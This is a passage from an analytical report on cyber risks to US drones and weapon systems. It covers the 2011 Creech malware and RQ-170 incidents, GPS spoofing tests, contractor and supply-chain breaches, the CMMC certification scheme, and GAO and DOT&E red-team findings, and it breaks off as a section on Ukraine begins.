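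In early October 2011 Noah Shachtman reported in Wired that a virus had infected the cockpits and was recording the pilots' keystrokes. The story is also available as Transcend Media Service's *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* (2011). The Air Force at first declined to comment, then issued a correction, Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011). The two accounts differ on several points:

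| Question | Shachtman's sources | The Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| What was the program? | A keylogger, which records every keystroke | A "credential stealer, not a keylogger" |
| Where was it? | In the cockpits, on classified and unclassified machines | On a stand-alone support network, separate from the flight controls |
| Who knew about it? | Staff at Creech, who did not tell the Air Force's network defenders | The network defenders, who found it on 15 September and told Creech |
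| How hard was it to remove? | It kept coming back until technicians erased whole hard drives | Standard tools detect this type at once and stop it spreading |

The first two disagreements are smaller than they appear. Recording keystrokes is a common way to steal passwords, so both descriptions could fit the same program. The Air Force acknowledged that the infected computers were part of the ground control system, so "cockpit" is an imprecise term with some basis.

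The third is a direct contradiction. Shachtman (2011) reported in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* that the 24th Air Force, which defends the service's networks, learned of the infection from his earlier article. Its automatic tools may have logged an alert in September that never reached the people he spoke to, but no public document settles the matter. The Los Angeles Times noted that the Air Force also did not address reports that the virus kept returning. Two weeks after the correction, an Air Force base in Wyoming published an article that still described a keylogger in the cockpits, but this is weak confirmation because the article closely followed Wired's wording and linked to its story.

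Nobody has shown that the malware was aimed at drones. An anonymous defence official told the Associated Press that thieves routinely use this type of malware to steal passwords from people who gamble or play games online, according to KIOS (2011). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*, General Robert Kehler, who headed US Strategic Command, said that it had come "from the wild", probably when someone changed a hard drive. In both accounts the pilots kept flying, and neither Shachtman's sources nor the Air Force reported any confirmed loss of secrets.

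The Air Force called the malware a "nuisance" and stressed that it could not corrupt files. But the drives that probably carried it also carried the crews' maps, so a program written to alter maps could have spread the same way. The military evidently considered the drives a serious risk, because it ordered drone units at other bases to stop using them.

### The drone that landed in Iran

On 29 November 2011 US operators lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that was spying for the CIA. Iran soon displayed it almost intact. *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes an Iranian engineer who said he was working on the captured aircraft. He said Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then sent false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan.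 He attributed the damage to the drone's underside to an error of a few metres in the landing site's altitude.

A senior US official called the claim "ludicrous", according to Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2011). US officials blamed a malfunction, partly because the drone was programmed to fly home if it lost its link, Dawn (2011) reported. But false position signals could misdirect a drone that flies home by satellite navigation, which weakens this argument.

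Other objections are stronger. Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft before sending it false GPS signals, which John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a think tank, called "almost like science fiction", according to the Iran Times. Military GPS receivers can also use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge than civilian ones. The engineer said cracking this protection was no harder than an Iranian hack of Google's security certificates, but did not explain how his colleagues had done it. Some Western specialists still found his story plausible. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, said even combat-grade GPS was very susceptible to manipulation.

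The American explanation has gaps too. The CIA could not reproduce the malfunction in its review, although a congressional official who knew of the review told Fox News that it had ruled out Iranian interference. The Iran Times reported a theory that bad data from the drone led its operator to land it in Iran by mistake. US officials had an obvious motive to deny that Iran could capture their drones, just as Iran had to boast that it could.

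A malfunction seems somewhat more likely than the engineer's full story, because it does not require Iran to have found a stealth drone, cut its link and defeated its protected navigation. But a malfunctioning drone would have been unlikely to come down in such good condition. Iran might also have jammed the link without controlling where the drone went. The public evidence does not rule out any of these explanations.

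### The test at White Sands

Researchers at the University of Texas soon tested whether the last part of Iran's story was possible. In June 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, Todd Humphreys and his students sent false GPS signals to the university's Hornet Mini, a small civilian helicopter drone that cost about $80,000. Accounts of the distance between the drone and their hand-built transmitter vary from half a kilometre to half a mile.

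*Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, reports that the transmitter made the drone's receiver calculate that it was rising straight up. The autopilot corrected for the false climb, so the drone descended. An attacker can do this without breaking into the drone's computer or imitating its pilot. If a drone is hovering at 100 metres and the false signals indicate a climb of two metres a second, an autopilot that relies on them will descend at about that rate. The drone will reach the ground in about 50 seconds, with its receiver still showing 100 metres.

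The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called this the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone with false GPS signals. It said that the loss over Iran had "underscored — but not proven" the danger. The test lends the engineer's story only limited support, because civilian GPS signals carry no encryption or proof of origin and the researchers knew exactly where their drone was. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), which covered the team's work with the drone's maker, described a takeover of "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". The result matters most for cheap drones with civilian receivers.

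### What onboard autonomy would fix

A drone that can finish its mission alone keeps working when an enemy jams its link. This helps the Air Force, whose long-distance drones depend on civilian satellites. *Accelerating Change*, an article by Yuji and Bryce from one of its drone units, calls this dependence an "Achilles heel". An autonomous drone can also transmit nothing for most of its flight, which leaves militants with little video to intercept. Its commanders will probably still want pictures, if only to see what it hit, so they will have to encrypt the video and distribute the keys.

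In the Iranian engineer's story, the jamming was useful because it left the drone to fly itself. False navigation signals are more dangerous when they mislead an autonomous weapon in that state, because it may attack in the wrong place, whereas a surveillance drone only lands in the wrong country. Suppose false signals make the invented drone from the missile-launcher example calculate its position as three kilometres south of where it really is. It will then search a square three kilometres north of the one the officer approved. Any forbidden zone in its mission file will shift north by the same distance, so a village that the officer excluded may lie outside the zone even though the drone is obeying every limit in its file.

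A pilot watching the video might notice that the roads did not match the map. But bad data can also fool a pilot, which is one theory of how the RQ-170 was lost. An autonomous drone can make a similar check by comparing GPS with other sources. Even the early Predator combined GPS with inertial navigation, which works out a position from the aircraft's movements without an outside signal. Inertial errors grow with time, so a drone on a long flight also needs a way to correct them, such as a camera that matches the ground below to a stored map.

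That would make the drone harder to misdirect by radio but more dependent on its maps and whatever loads them. Malware or tampered firmware could enter by the same route. At Creech, removable drives carried map updates to crews, who could compare the maps with live video. On an autonomous drone, an altered map could corrupt both the navigation and the check meant to catch navigation errors.

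## Breaches through contractors and software suppliers

The US Department of Defense buys goods and services from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. These companies design aircraft, write software and run cloud platforms, so much of what an enemy would like to steal or alter is on computers that the military does not own. The hackers who took South Korea's war plans started by breaching an antivirus company. In the United States, intruders have copied aircraft designs from manufacturers and hidden code in a software company's updates. Microsoft also let engineers in China help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems.

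### Stolen aircraft designs

From October 2008 to March 2014, a Chinese aviation businessman named Su Bin helped two people in China steal military data from American companies, including Boeing. He admitted this in a March 2016 plea agreement, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’*.

The hackers could get into the companies' networks, but they needed someone who knew aircraft to tell them what to take. Su emailed them advice on which people, companies and technologies to target. One of the hackers sent him lists of the files they could reach. Su chose which to steal and later translated some of them into Chinese. The group also wrote reports on the value of the stolen data, addressed to a department of the Chinese army's general staff, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Conspired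 to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Computer Systems*. A judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison and a $10,000 fine. He had hoped to sell the data but never made any money from it, according to a Los Angeles Times article quoted by SOFREP, a military news site.

The Register (2016) mentions a claimed 630,000 files, totaling 65 gigabytes, on the C-17 transport aircraft. The figure may be inflated if it came from the group's own reports, because the group wanted to impress its customers.

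Su's role in the theft of F-35 data is less clear. The Justice Department's announcements name only the C-17 and "certain fighter jets". HeraldNet's *Businessman gets nearly 4 years for hacking Boeing* reports that, according to court records, the group also targeted the F-22 and the F-35. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2009 that intruders, apparently from China, had copied several terabytes of F-35 design data after getting in partly through contractors' networks. China denied involvement. Su's conspiracy was only six months old at the time, and nobody has publicly shown that his partners took part in that theft.

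The Justice Department described the data stolen in Su's case as sensitive and export-controlled and did not mention classified files. An enemy can still learn a lot from such material, and the damage lasts because an air force may fly the same aircraft for 40 years. For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent of the blueprints would include the source code and the trained AI model. An enemy with a copy could privately test disguises and false signals on it, thousands of times if necessary, until one worked.

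### A tampered update with a valid signature

SolarWinds, a Texas software company, sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. In the spring of 2020 it sent out Orion updates that contained a backdoor, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The White House said in February 2021 that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That April, the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, but Russia denied responsibility.

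As security experts recommend, the customers had installed the latest version and their computers had checked its digital signature, but the check did not protect them. Before a company releases an update, its programmers write source code, and a build server turns it into a program that computers can run. The company then calculates a short fingerprint of the finished program and signs it with a secret key. The customer's computer recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. If anyone has altered the program on its way to the customer, the fingerprints will not match.

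The intruders had broken into the build process. Their malware waited until the server started to build Orion, swapped one source file for an altered version, and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine key. Customers' computers correctly confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since the signing, but the signature could not reveal a change made earlier. Testing might have missed it too, because the backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks before it contacted its operators.

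The Pentagon, a SolarWinds customer, said in December 2020 that it had so far found no evidence that its networks had been compromised. It was too early to be sure, since the intruders had spent months inside other organisations before the security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that same month. But the Pentagon's networks may well have escaped, because the intruders followed up on fewer than one in a hundred of the customers who had installed the update. An organisation could have had the backdoor on its servers without anyone using it.

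After the breach, SolarWinds began building each release on separate systems and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to alter all of them in the same way to go unnoticed. In May 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to set security standards for how their suppliers develop software. A military could demand a similar comparison of builds before it loads an update onto its drones. This check would be slow, and some commercial suppliers would refuse to hand over the source code needed for an independent rebuild.

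### Engineers in China on the Pentagon's cloud

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. Because the Pentagon restricted foreigners' access to such data, Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances who took instructions from the engineers and entered the commands themselves.

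Many of the escorts knew far less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. If an engineer sent a script and described it as a firewall repair, an escort might have had no way to tell whether it also did something else. Much like the operators in Puscas's hypothetical strike on the buses, the escorts had the authority to refuse but lacked the information to know when they should.

Microsoft said it had followed the government's requirements and had other safeguards. ProPublica did not report a theft, but the risk it described was serious because the engineers did not have to steal a credential or find a software flaw. Chinese law also gives the authorities broad powers to demand help from people and companies in China.

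Within days of the article, Microsoft said its teams in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud. In August 2025 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon had sent the company a formal letter of concern. He also ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and a separate investigation into whether the engineers had left anything harmful in the systems. The Pentagon later barred its cloud suppliers from using staff in China for this work.

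The ban closes the most obvious gap and is fairly easy to enforce, but it does less to address the escorts' lack of expertise. A foreign intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail an engineer in Ohio, and an escort who cannot read a script offers no better protection against that engineer. Reviewers who understand the commands, and records that let investigators reconstruct them later, would help in both cases.

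### Fifty suppliers and one shared program

Even careful suppliers add up to a large risk if there are enough of them. Suppose that a drone programme has 50 suppliers, and that each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in any one year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all 50 get through the year safely is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

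1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Cutting each supplier's risk to 1% would reduce the total to about 39%, which is still uncomfortable.

The calculation assumes that a breach at one company makes a breach at another no more likely. SolarWinds is a good reason to doubt this, since one altered program reached thousands of organisations at once. In the extreme case, all 50 suppliers use the same network monitor and their entire 2% risk comes from it. The chance of at least one breach in a year then falls from 64% to 2%, but any breach hits all 50 suppliers. The average number of breached suppliers stays at one a year, while the chance that ten or more are breached in the same year rises from about one in 20 million with independent risks to one in 50 with the shared program.

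Real suppliers fall in between. They have their own careless employees and unpatched servers, but many also use the same few cloud platforms, login services and software libraries. A programme manager who has checked 50 companies one by one may therefore understand the ordinary risk well but know almost nothing about the worst case. To estimate the worst case, the manager would have to find out which services and software the companies share, including those from suppliers that never signed a contract with the military.

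### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

The Pentagon's main remedy for weak security at its contractors is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires companies to show that they protect the government information they hold. Most of the underlying rules are older. Since 2017, contractors with "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive but not classified) have had to follow a list of security measures from NIST, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. For years the government largely accepted contractors' own claims that they complied. When the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were violating the standards.

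The Pentagon announced a first version of the scheme in 2019, and companies complained that it was complicated and expensive. The simpler version that it completed in 2024 has three levels, which GAO describes as follows:

| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
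| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that is critical and needs more protection | The same 110, plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also confirm each year that it still complies.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme in four phases. Self-assessments became a condition of some contracts on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were to follow in November 2026 and the Level 3 reviews in November 2027. The scheme was to be in force for all the contracts it covers by November 2028.

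The CMMC scheme got no further than its first phase. On 13 July 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, suspended the second phase and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole scheme. Its agencies also had to remove the outside and Level 3 assessments from existing contracts and open tenders, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. Contractors must still follow the security rules and assess themselves, and the government inspects some of them. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. The outside assessments were still on hold in December, when a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon for bypassing public rulemaking, according to *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers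 and colleagues, 2026).

### Is the certification worth its cost?

Cost was the main reason for the suspension. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside Level 2 assessment, including roughly $31,000 for the assessors. According to CSIS, the Small Business Administration (SBA) puts the total cost of compliance as high as $594,000. The SBA (2026) said that the burden had led many firms to leave defence work or consider leaving. The Pentagon can't easily do without small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of its suppliers.

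CSIS replies that some critics confuse the price of an assessment with the price of meeting the standards. The Pentagon's estimate leaves out new equipment and security staff because contractors should have had these since 2017. This answer is fair to an established contractor that has been breaking the rules, but less fair to a start-up that is bidding for its first contract and has to pay for everything before it earns anything. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans for such companies. Some of the cost is avoidable, because large contractors often demand Level 2 from subcontractors that never see controlled information, in case they need it later.

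The shortage of assessors is a harder objection to answer. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and that only about 100 organisations could carry them out, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. On a three-year cycle, each organisation would have to assess more than 300 companies a year. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits the assessors, counted over 1,100 individual assessors in August 2026, up from 633 in late 2025, and expected to have enough by the end of 2028. But assessors had certified only about 2,000 contractors since early 2025. At that pace, certifying 100,000 companies would take more than 70 years. Even if Davies's figure is several times too high, the November deadline was unrealistic. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon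 had no documented plan for a shortage, and that granting waivers instead could undermine the scheme.

Davies also objected that the scheme rewards companies for ticking boxes. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said in September, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, because an assessment describes a network on one day while attackers keep changing their methods. She added that the scheme protects data but ignores the operational technology on factory production lines. The Cyber AB, which had to go through an assessment itself, concedes that much of the required paperwork was out of proportion to the security it added. But it said some requirements make a real difference, such as multifactor authentication, tight limits on what each user can access, and prompt patching.

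The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessments, but its best argument for them comes from its own experience. It assessed itself first and later found that its staff had been less rigorous than the outsiders who followed. People who run a company's network have little reason to tell their bosses about its faults. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors were doubting their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, also argued against loosening the standard.

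The box-ticking objection is a good reason to cut paperwork and check more often, but a poor reason to rely on self-assessment, which also describes the network on one day and uses the same list of requirements. The suspension therefore keeps most of the requirements but removes the independent check on whether suppliers' answers are true. The lack of assessors justified a delay, but the Pentagon could have started by assessing the suppliers that hold the most sensitive weapons data.

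Even a fully working scheme would cover only part of the problem. It might have made Su Bin's thefts harder, because it concerns how contractors store information. It would probably have done little about SolarWinds, whose customers needed to know whether the product was free of malicious code. The problem with the escorts was who gave commands on a cloud platform, and the government approves such platforms mainly under a separate scheme, FedRAMP.

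### What suppliers put inside an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon contains parts from many companies that may never handle controlled information or think of themselves as defence contractors. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan. Wyatt (2023) points out in *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence* that China could threaten this supply, which might leave a military unable to build or repair its weapons in a war. A chip could also contain a deliberate fault, but it is difficult to alter a design or production line unnoticed, so a shortage seems more likely.

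Cameras, radars and satellite-navigation receivers usually come with built-in software. If someone tampers with that software, encryption does not help, just as it does not help against a false radar report. Comparing readings from two sensors helps only if they do not share the compromised component.

Most modern software also includes open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, and which volunteers often maintain. Outsiders can check this code for flaws, but there is no guarantee that anyone does. In 2024 a contributor slipped a backdoor into XZ Utils, a small project used in many versions of the Linux operating system, after spending about two years gaining trust within the project. A Microsoft engineer noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and found the backdoor before it spread widely. A weapon's manufacturer might not know that its software depends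 on such a project unless it keeps a full list of the software's components. Training data can also come from suppliers, and Wyatt notes that poisoned data can harm even an AI system behind an air gap.

Commercial programs add more code that was not written for military use, and outside applications have introduced flaws into the US Army's new command software. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has called the Pentagon's growing dependence on commercial software a security concern, according to Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare*. He also complained that the Pentagon's purchasing rules suit hardware that stays the same after delivery. When software changes every few weeks, it can be unclear who is responsible for a flaw introduced by an update, and Caine wants contracts that share the risk between the government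 and the company.

A supplier can also disagree with the military about how its product may be used. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to lift its contractual restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and the White House ordered agencies to phase out its tools. A federal judge temporarily blocked the ban in March. The dispute did not involve a breach, but a military that builds its planning software around one company's model may have to replace it at short notice if the company withdraws it or the government bans it.

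## What red teams found in US weapon systems

A military can test the security of weapons full of outside companies' code by asking a red team to attack them. The US military does this regularly but keeps most of the results secret. The fullest public summary is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO wrote it for the Senate Armed Services Committee when the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion developing its major weapons.

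GAO auditors read security test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons still in development. Military test organisations ran the tests, supervised by the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The auditors also interviewed officials from nine weapon programmes. They found that nearly all the major weapons that went through operational testing in those years had flaws an enemy could use to compromise their missions.

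GAO did not give the number behind "nearly all", and most of its examples each come from a single test. The examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. Because GAO did not name the weapons, outsiders cannot check whether the programmes fixed the flaws before troops received the equipment.

### How the testers got in

In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet.

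Some weapons had the right defences but used them badly. One system gave ordinary users fewer privileges than administrators but left its internal traffic unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. Weak control over what each user can do is a persistent problem, and a 2025 Army memo described it in new command software.

Once inside, one team watched the operators' screens live and could manipulate the system. Another made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. Parts of some systems shut down when testers scanned them, a basic way of finding out what is on a network. Testers had to stop one test for safety reasons after a scan.

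One weapon did better. It kept out remote attackers but did not stop authorised users or outsiders who could physically reach it, such as a visitor touring a ship.

### Ignored alarms and known flaws

The defenders often did not realize they were under attack. One team worked for several weeks without being noticed, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system to interrupt its mission, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed.

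Some operators missed intrusions that their systems had detected. One system's intrusion detector flagged the testers, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In other tests, the system logs recorded the intrusion but nobody read them. A person supervising an autonomous weapon could easily start ignoring warnings too, especially if the software raises many false alarms.

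Testers also exploited flaws that the programmes already knew about. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had worked out a solution but had not put it in place because of contractor error. In another test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

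### Were the tests unrealistic?

Many programme officials told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a security assessment. They pointed to the defences they had installed, and several noted that weapons usually have no direct connection to the internet. Some who had seen bad test results dismissed them as unrealistic, saying the testers had more access and information than an enemy would.

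A list of defences is weak evidence that a weapon is secure, since testers routinely got past listed defences. The lack of an internet connection is a better argument, but a weapon's radio and radar receivers also take in outside signals. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions.

The complaint about inside information is partly fair. A test that starts with a user account is a poor measure of how hard it is to get one, and that step might stop an outsider. But test organisations replied that real enemies have far more time and money, and that the extra access lets testers imitate a capable enemy within a short test. Real enemies have also obtained inside information. The hackers who took South Korea's war plans first studied the source code of its antivirus software, and Su Bin's partners stole aircraft designs. Physical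 access may also be easier to get than the officials assumed. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office sponsored nine missions in fiscal 2025 to test the physical security of military sites. At several sites, the teams found weaknesses that would let an intruder go on to attack the computers.

The objection also doesn't apply to many of the findings. An attacker can look up a default password on the internet without inside information, and operators who ignore an alarm will do so regardless of how the intruder got in.

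In other ways, the tests made the weapons look safer than they were. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. The testers mostly used basic to moderate methods and looked for the easiest way in, so they missed other flaws. One team could not attack a contractor's corporate network, even though the weapon relied on it, and another was not allowed to attack through classified networks.

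Time makes a large difference. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw in any given week. A two-week test will find it about 10% of the time. An enemy with the same skill who can keep trying for a year has a chance of

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93, or 93%.

Discussing the nine-second password, one test official similarly told GAO that it hardly matters whether a password takes hours or days to break if an enemy can spend months attacking a weapon.

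The calculation assumes that the enemy can probe the weapon as freely as the testers can, which is often untrue. An enemy may have to work from a distance, avoid discovery and keep its access until a war starts, by which time the owner may have changed the software. The crew may also have a backup that lets them finish the mission. A successful test therefore shows that a way in exists under the test's conditions, but not how likely an enemy is to use it in battle. A failed test shows even less, because a more patient team might have succeeded.

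### Contracts without security requirements

Part of the problem was that, until about 2014, the Pentagon concentrated on protecting its office networks and paid little attention to the security of weapons. Some programme offices tried to avoid security assessments, arguing that nobody had given them security requirements to meet. The Pentagon then issued or revised at least 15 policies and guides, and Congress ordered it to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019.

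GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reports some progress. The weapon programmes GAO selected for this review had done or planned more security testing during development than earlier programmes had. Earlier testing helps because a flaw is usually cheaper to fix before the design is finished.

GAO auditors examined five programmes (a radar, an anti-jamming device, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile). Three of the five had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded the contracts, according to Defense Daily, and none of the contracts set out how the government would decide whether the product was secure enough to accept. Contractors told GAO that the government's requests often contained only general phrases such as "be cyber resilient", HSToday reported. That phrase is too vague for engineers to design to or for testers to check a weapon against. A usable requirement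 might specify that the weapon must alert its crew within five minutes when an unknown device connects, and describe how this will be tested.

A contractor is responsible only for what the contract says, so the government may have to pay extra for security the contract left out. Of the military services, only the Air Force had guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into contracts, according to Nextgov's *Air Force Only Service to Develop Cybersecurity Requirements for Weapon Systems Contracts* (2021).

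Better contracts mainly help new weapons. Officials told GAO in 2018 that the Pentagon's late start on weapon cybersecurity would have long-lasting effects. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had a generation of weapons designed without enough attention to it. These older weapons can also endanger newer ones that connect to them.

### Why a patch takes months

Officials from one programme told GAO they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. The parts of a weapon depend on each other, so a change to one can disrupt another. A bad patch is also more dangerous in an aircraft or missile than in an email system, because it could kill people.

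After the tests, officials may have to review the weapon's authority to operate, and a change to flight or firing software can also require a new safety certification. Technicians then need access to the weapon. Some deployed weapons must return to particular locations to receive new software, and commanders do not like to take a ship or aircraft out of service for a patch.

These delays add up. Suppose testing a patch takes three months, approval takes another month, and a ship visits the right port every six months. If the ship leaves port just before the approval, it will sail with the flaw for about ten months after the patch came out. Attackers can move faster than that, partly because a published patch shows them where the flaw is. In mid-May 2017, hackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax through a flaw whose patch had come out in March.

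Older weapons are even harder to patch. A weapon may stay in service for decades, long after the makers of its processors and operating system have stopped supporting them. An old processor may also lack the speed or memory to run newer software. Replacing it can mean redesigning and retesting much of the weapon.

The F-35 shows how difficult software updates can be even for a modern aircraft. Its developers maintain separate software for its older and newer onboard computers. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E found the latest software for the newer computers unsuitable for dedicated operational testing. The software for the older ones was mostly unusable for further operational tests for much of the year, partly because it was unstable. The programme intends it to be the last version those aircraft receive. According to DOT&E, the manufacturer had delivered 812 F-35s to the US services by the end of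 September 2025, only 158 of them with the newer computers. These delays concerned new combat features rather than security patches, but a security fix that depends on the same release must also wait.

Delaying a patch is sometimes right when the flaw is hard to reach and the weapon is about to go into combat, because an untested patch may be more dangerous than the flaw. The owner can also disconnect the vulnerable part, monitor it more closely, or design the weapon to work without it. But the owner has to know the part is there, and Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that programme offices may not know which industrial control systems, such as those that run a ship's engines, their weapons contain.

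### What improved by 2025

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, meaning that they could withstand the threats it tested them against. Over the previous nine years, it judged 40 of 132 survivable, or about 30%.

The sample is too small to establish a trend. If each system still had a 30% chance of passing, at least 6 of 12 would pass about one year in eight by luck. "Survivable" also covers resistance to jamming and physical attack, as well as cybersecurity. Still, cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason systems fell short in 2025.

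Evidence from military exercises is more promising, although it concerns networks and their defenders more than individual weapons. DOT&E's cyber programme supported over 70 assessments in fiscal 2025, and its red teams found it harder to get into networks and stay there. Crews on Navy ships reported more of the simulated attacks than before. DOT&E attributed this to cyber defence teams aboard and to the response plans those teams circulated before each assessment. This is an improvement on the crews who mistook an attack for an ordinary crash, but the plans may have made the Navy crews more alert than they would be on a normal day.

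The red teams may have had difficulty because networks have become more secure or because the testers have fallen behind. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E had already found a gap between its red teams and the most advanced adversaries, according to ExecutiveGov. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for several new technologies, including cyber and AI. Both causes probably contributed, since the 2025 report also calls for more resources for the red teams. AI models that can attack test networks might eventually make up for part of the shortage.

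Some red teams now stay on military networks for long periods, as a foreign intelligence service would, which addresses the complaint that short tests reveal too little. But commands still avoid simulated attacks that might disrupt their training, so even these longer exercises probably understate what a determined enemy would do.

Other limits on testing from 2018 remain. DOT&E considered the testing adequate in only 16 of 26 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, about the same proportion as in earlier years. A recurring limitation was that testers could not attack certain networks or subsystems. Some important systems have hardly been tested. The Pentagon's IT agency has linked the login systems of the Army, Navy and Air Force through a shared hub on the unclassified network, and plans another hub for SIPRNet. It does not intend to pay for operational tests of either, although an intruder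 who compromised a hub might be able to impersonate users across several services. DOT&E also had too little data to judge how well the tools US Cyber Command uses in its own operations would hold up under cyberattack.

### Cuts at the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. He said redundant functions at the office slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. Civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

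The changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Staff told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". In August 2025, DOT&E had too few staff to observe another Pentagon organisation's cybersecurity test of the military's Microsoft-based office software.

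The office also removed 90 programmes from its oversight list after Hegseth's order, Breaking Defense reported. Some removals were harmless because the Pentagon had cancelled the programme or merged it with another. In other cases, the office decided the programme no longer needed oversight. The share of the list removed is unclear because Breaking Defense gives a total of 173 programmes for May 2025, before the removals, while DOT&E gives the same total for the end of September.

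The cuts came as the Pentagon was trying to field weapons faster. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E had received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A fast-track weapon may reach troops before a red team has tested it for even the 41 hours one team had in GAO's study, though speed can also improve security if it gets patches to troops sooner.

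## Attacks on satellite links, battlefield software and drones in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers on each side have attacked the other country's military networks. Most of the public evidence comes from the victims, their allies and the companies involved, all of whom have reasons to play down some losses and publicize others.

### How jamming differs from hacking

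Press reports often confuse two ways of disrupting a drone or a radio link. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a receiver is listening to, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. A hacker gets a computer to do something its owner did not authorise. The difference affects who can carry out the attack, how far it spreads and how the victim recovers:

| | Jamming | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
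| What the attacker needs | A strong enough transmitter within range | A software flaw, a credential or a user who falls for a trick |
| What it harms | Availability | Confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| How far it reaches | Receivers on that frequency in one area | Possibly every device that obeys the same server, in any country |
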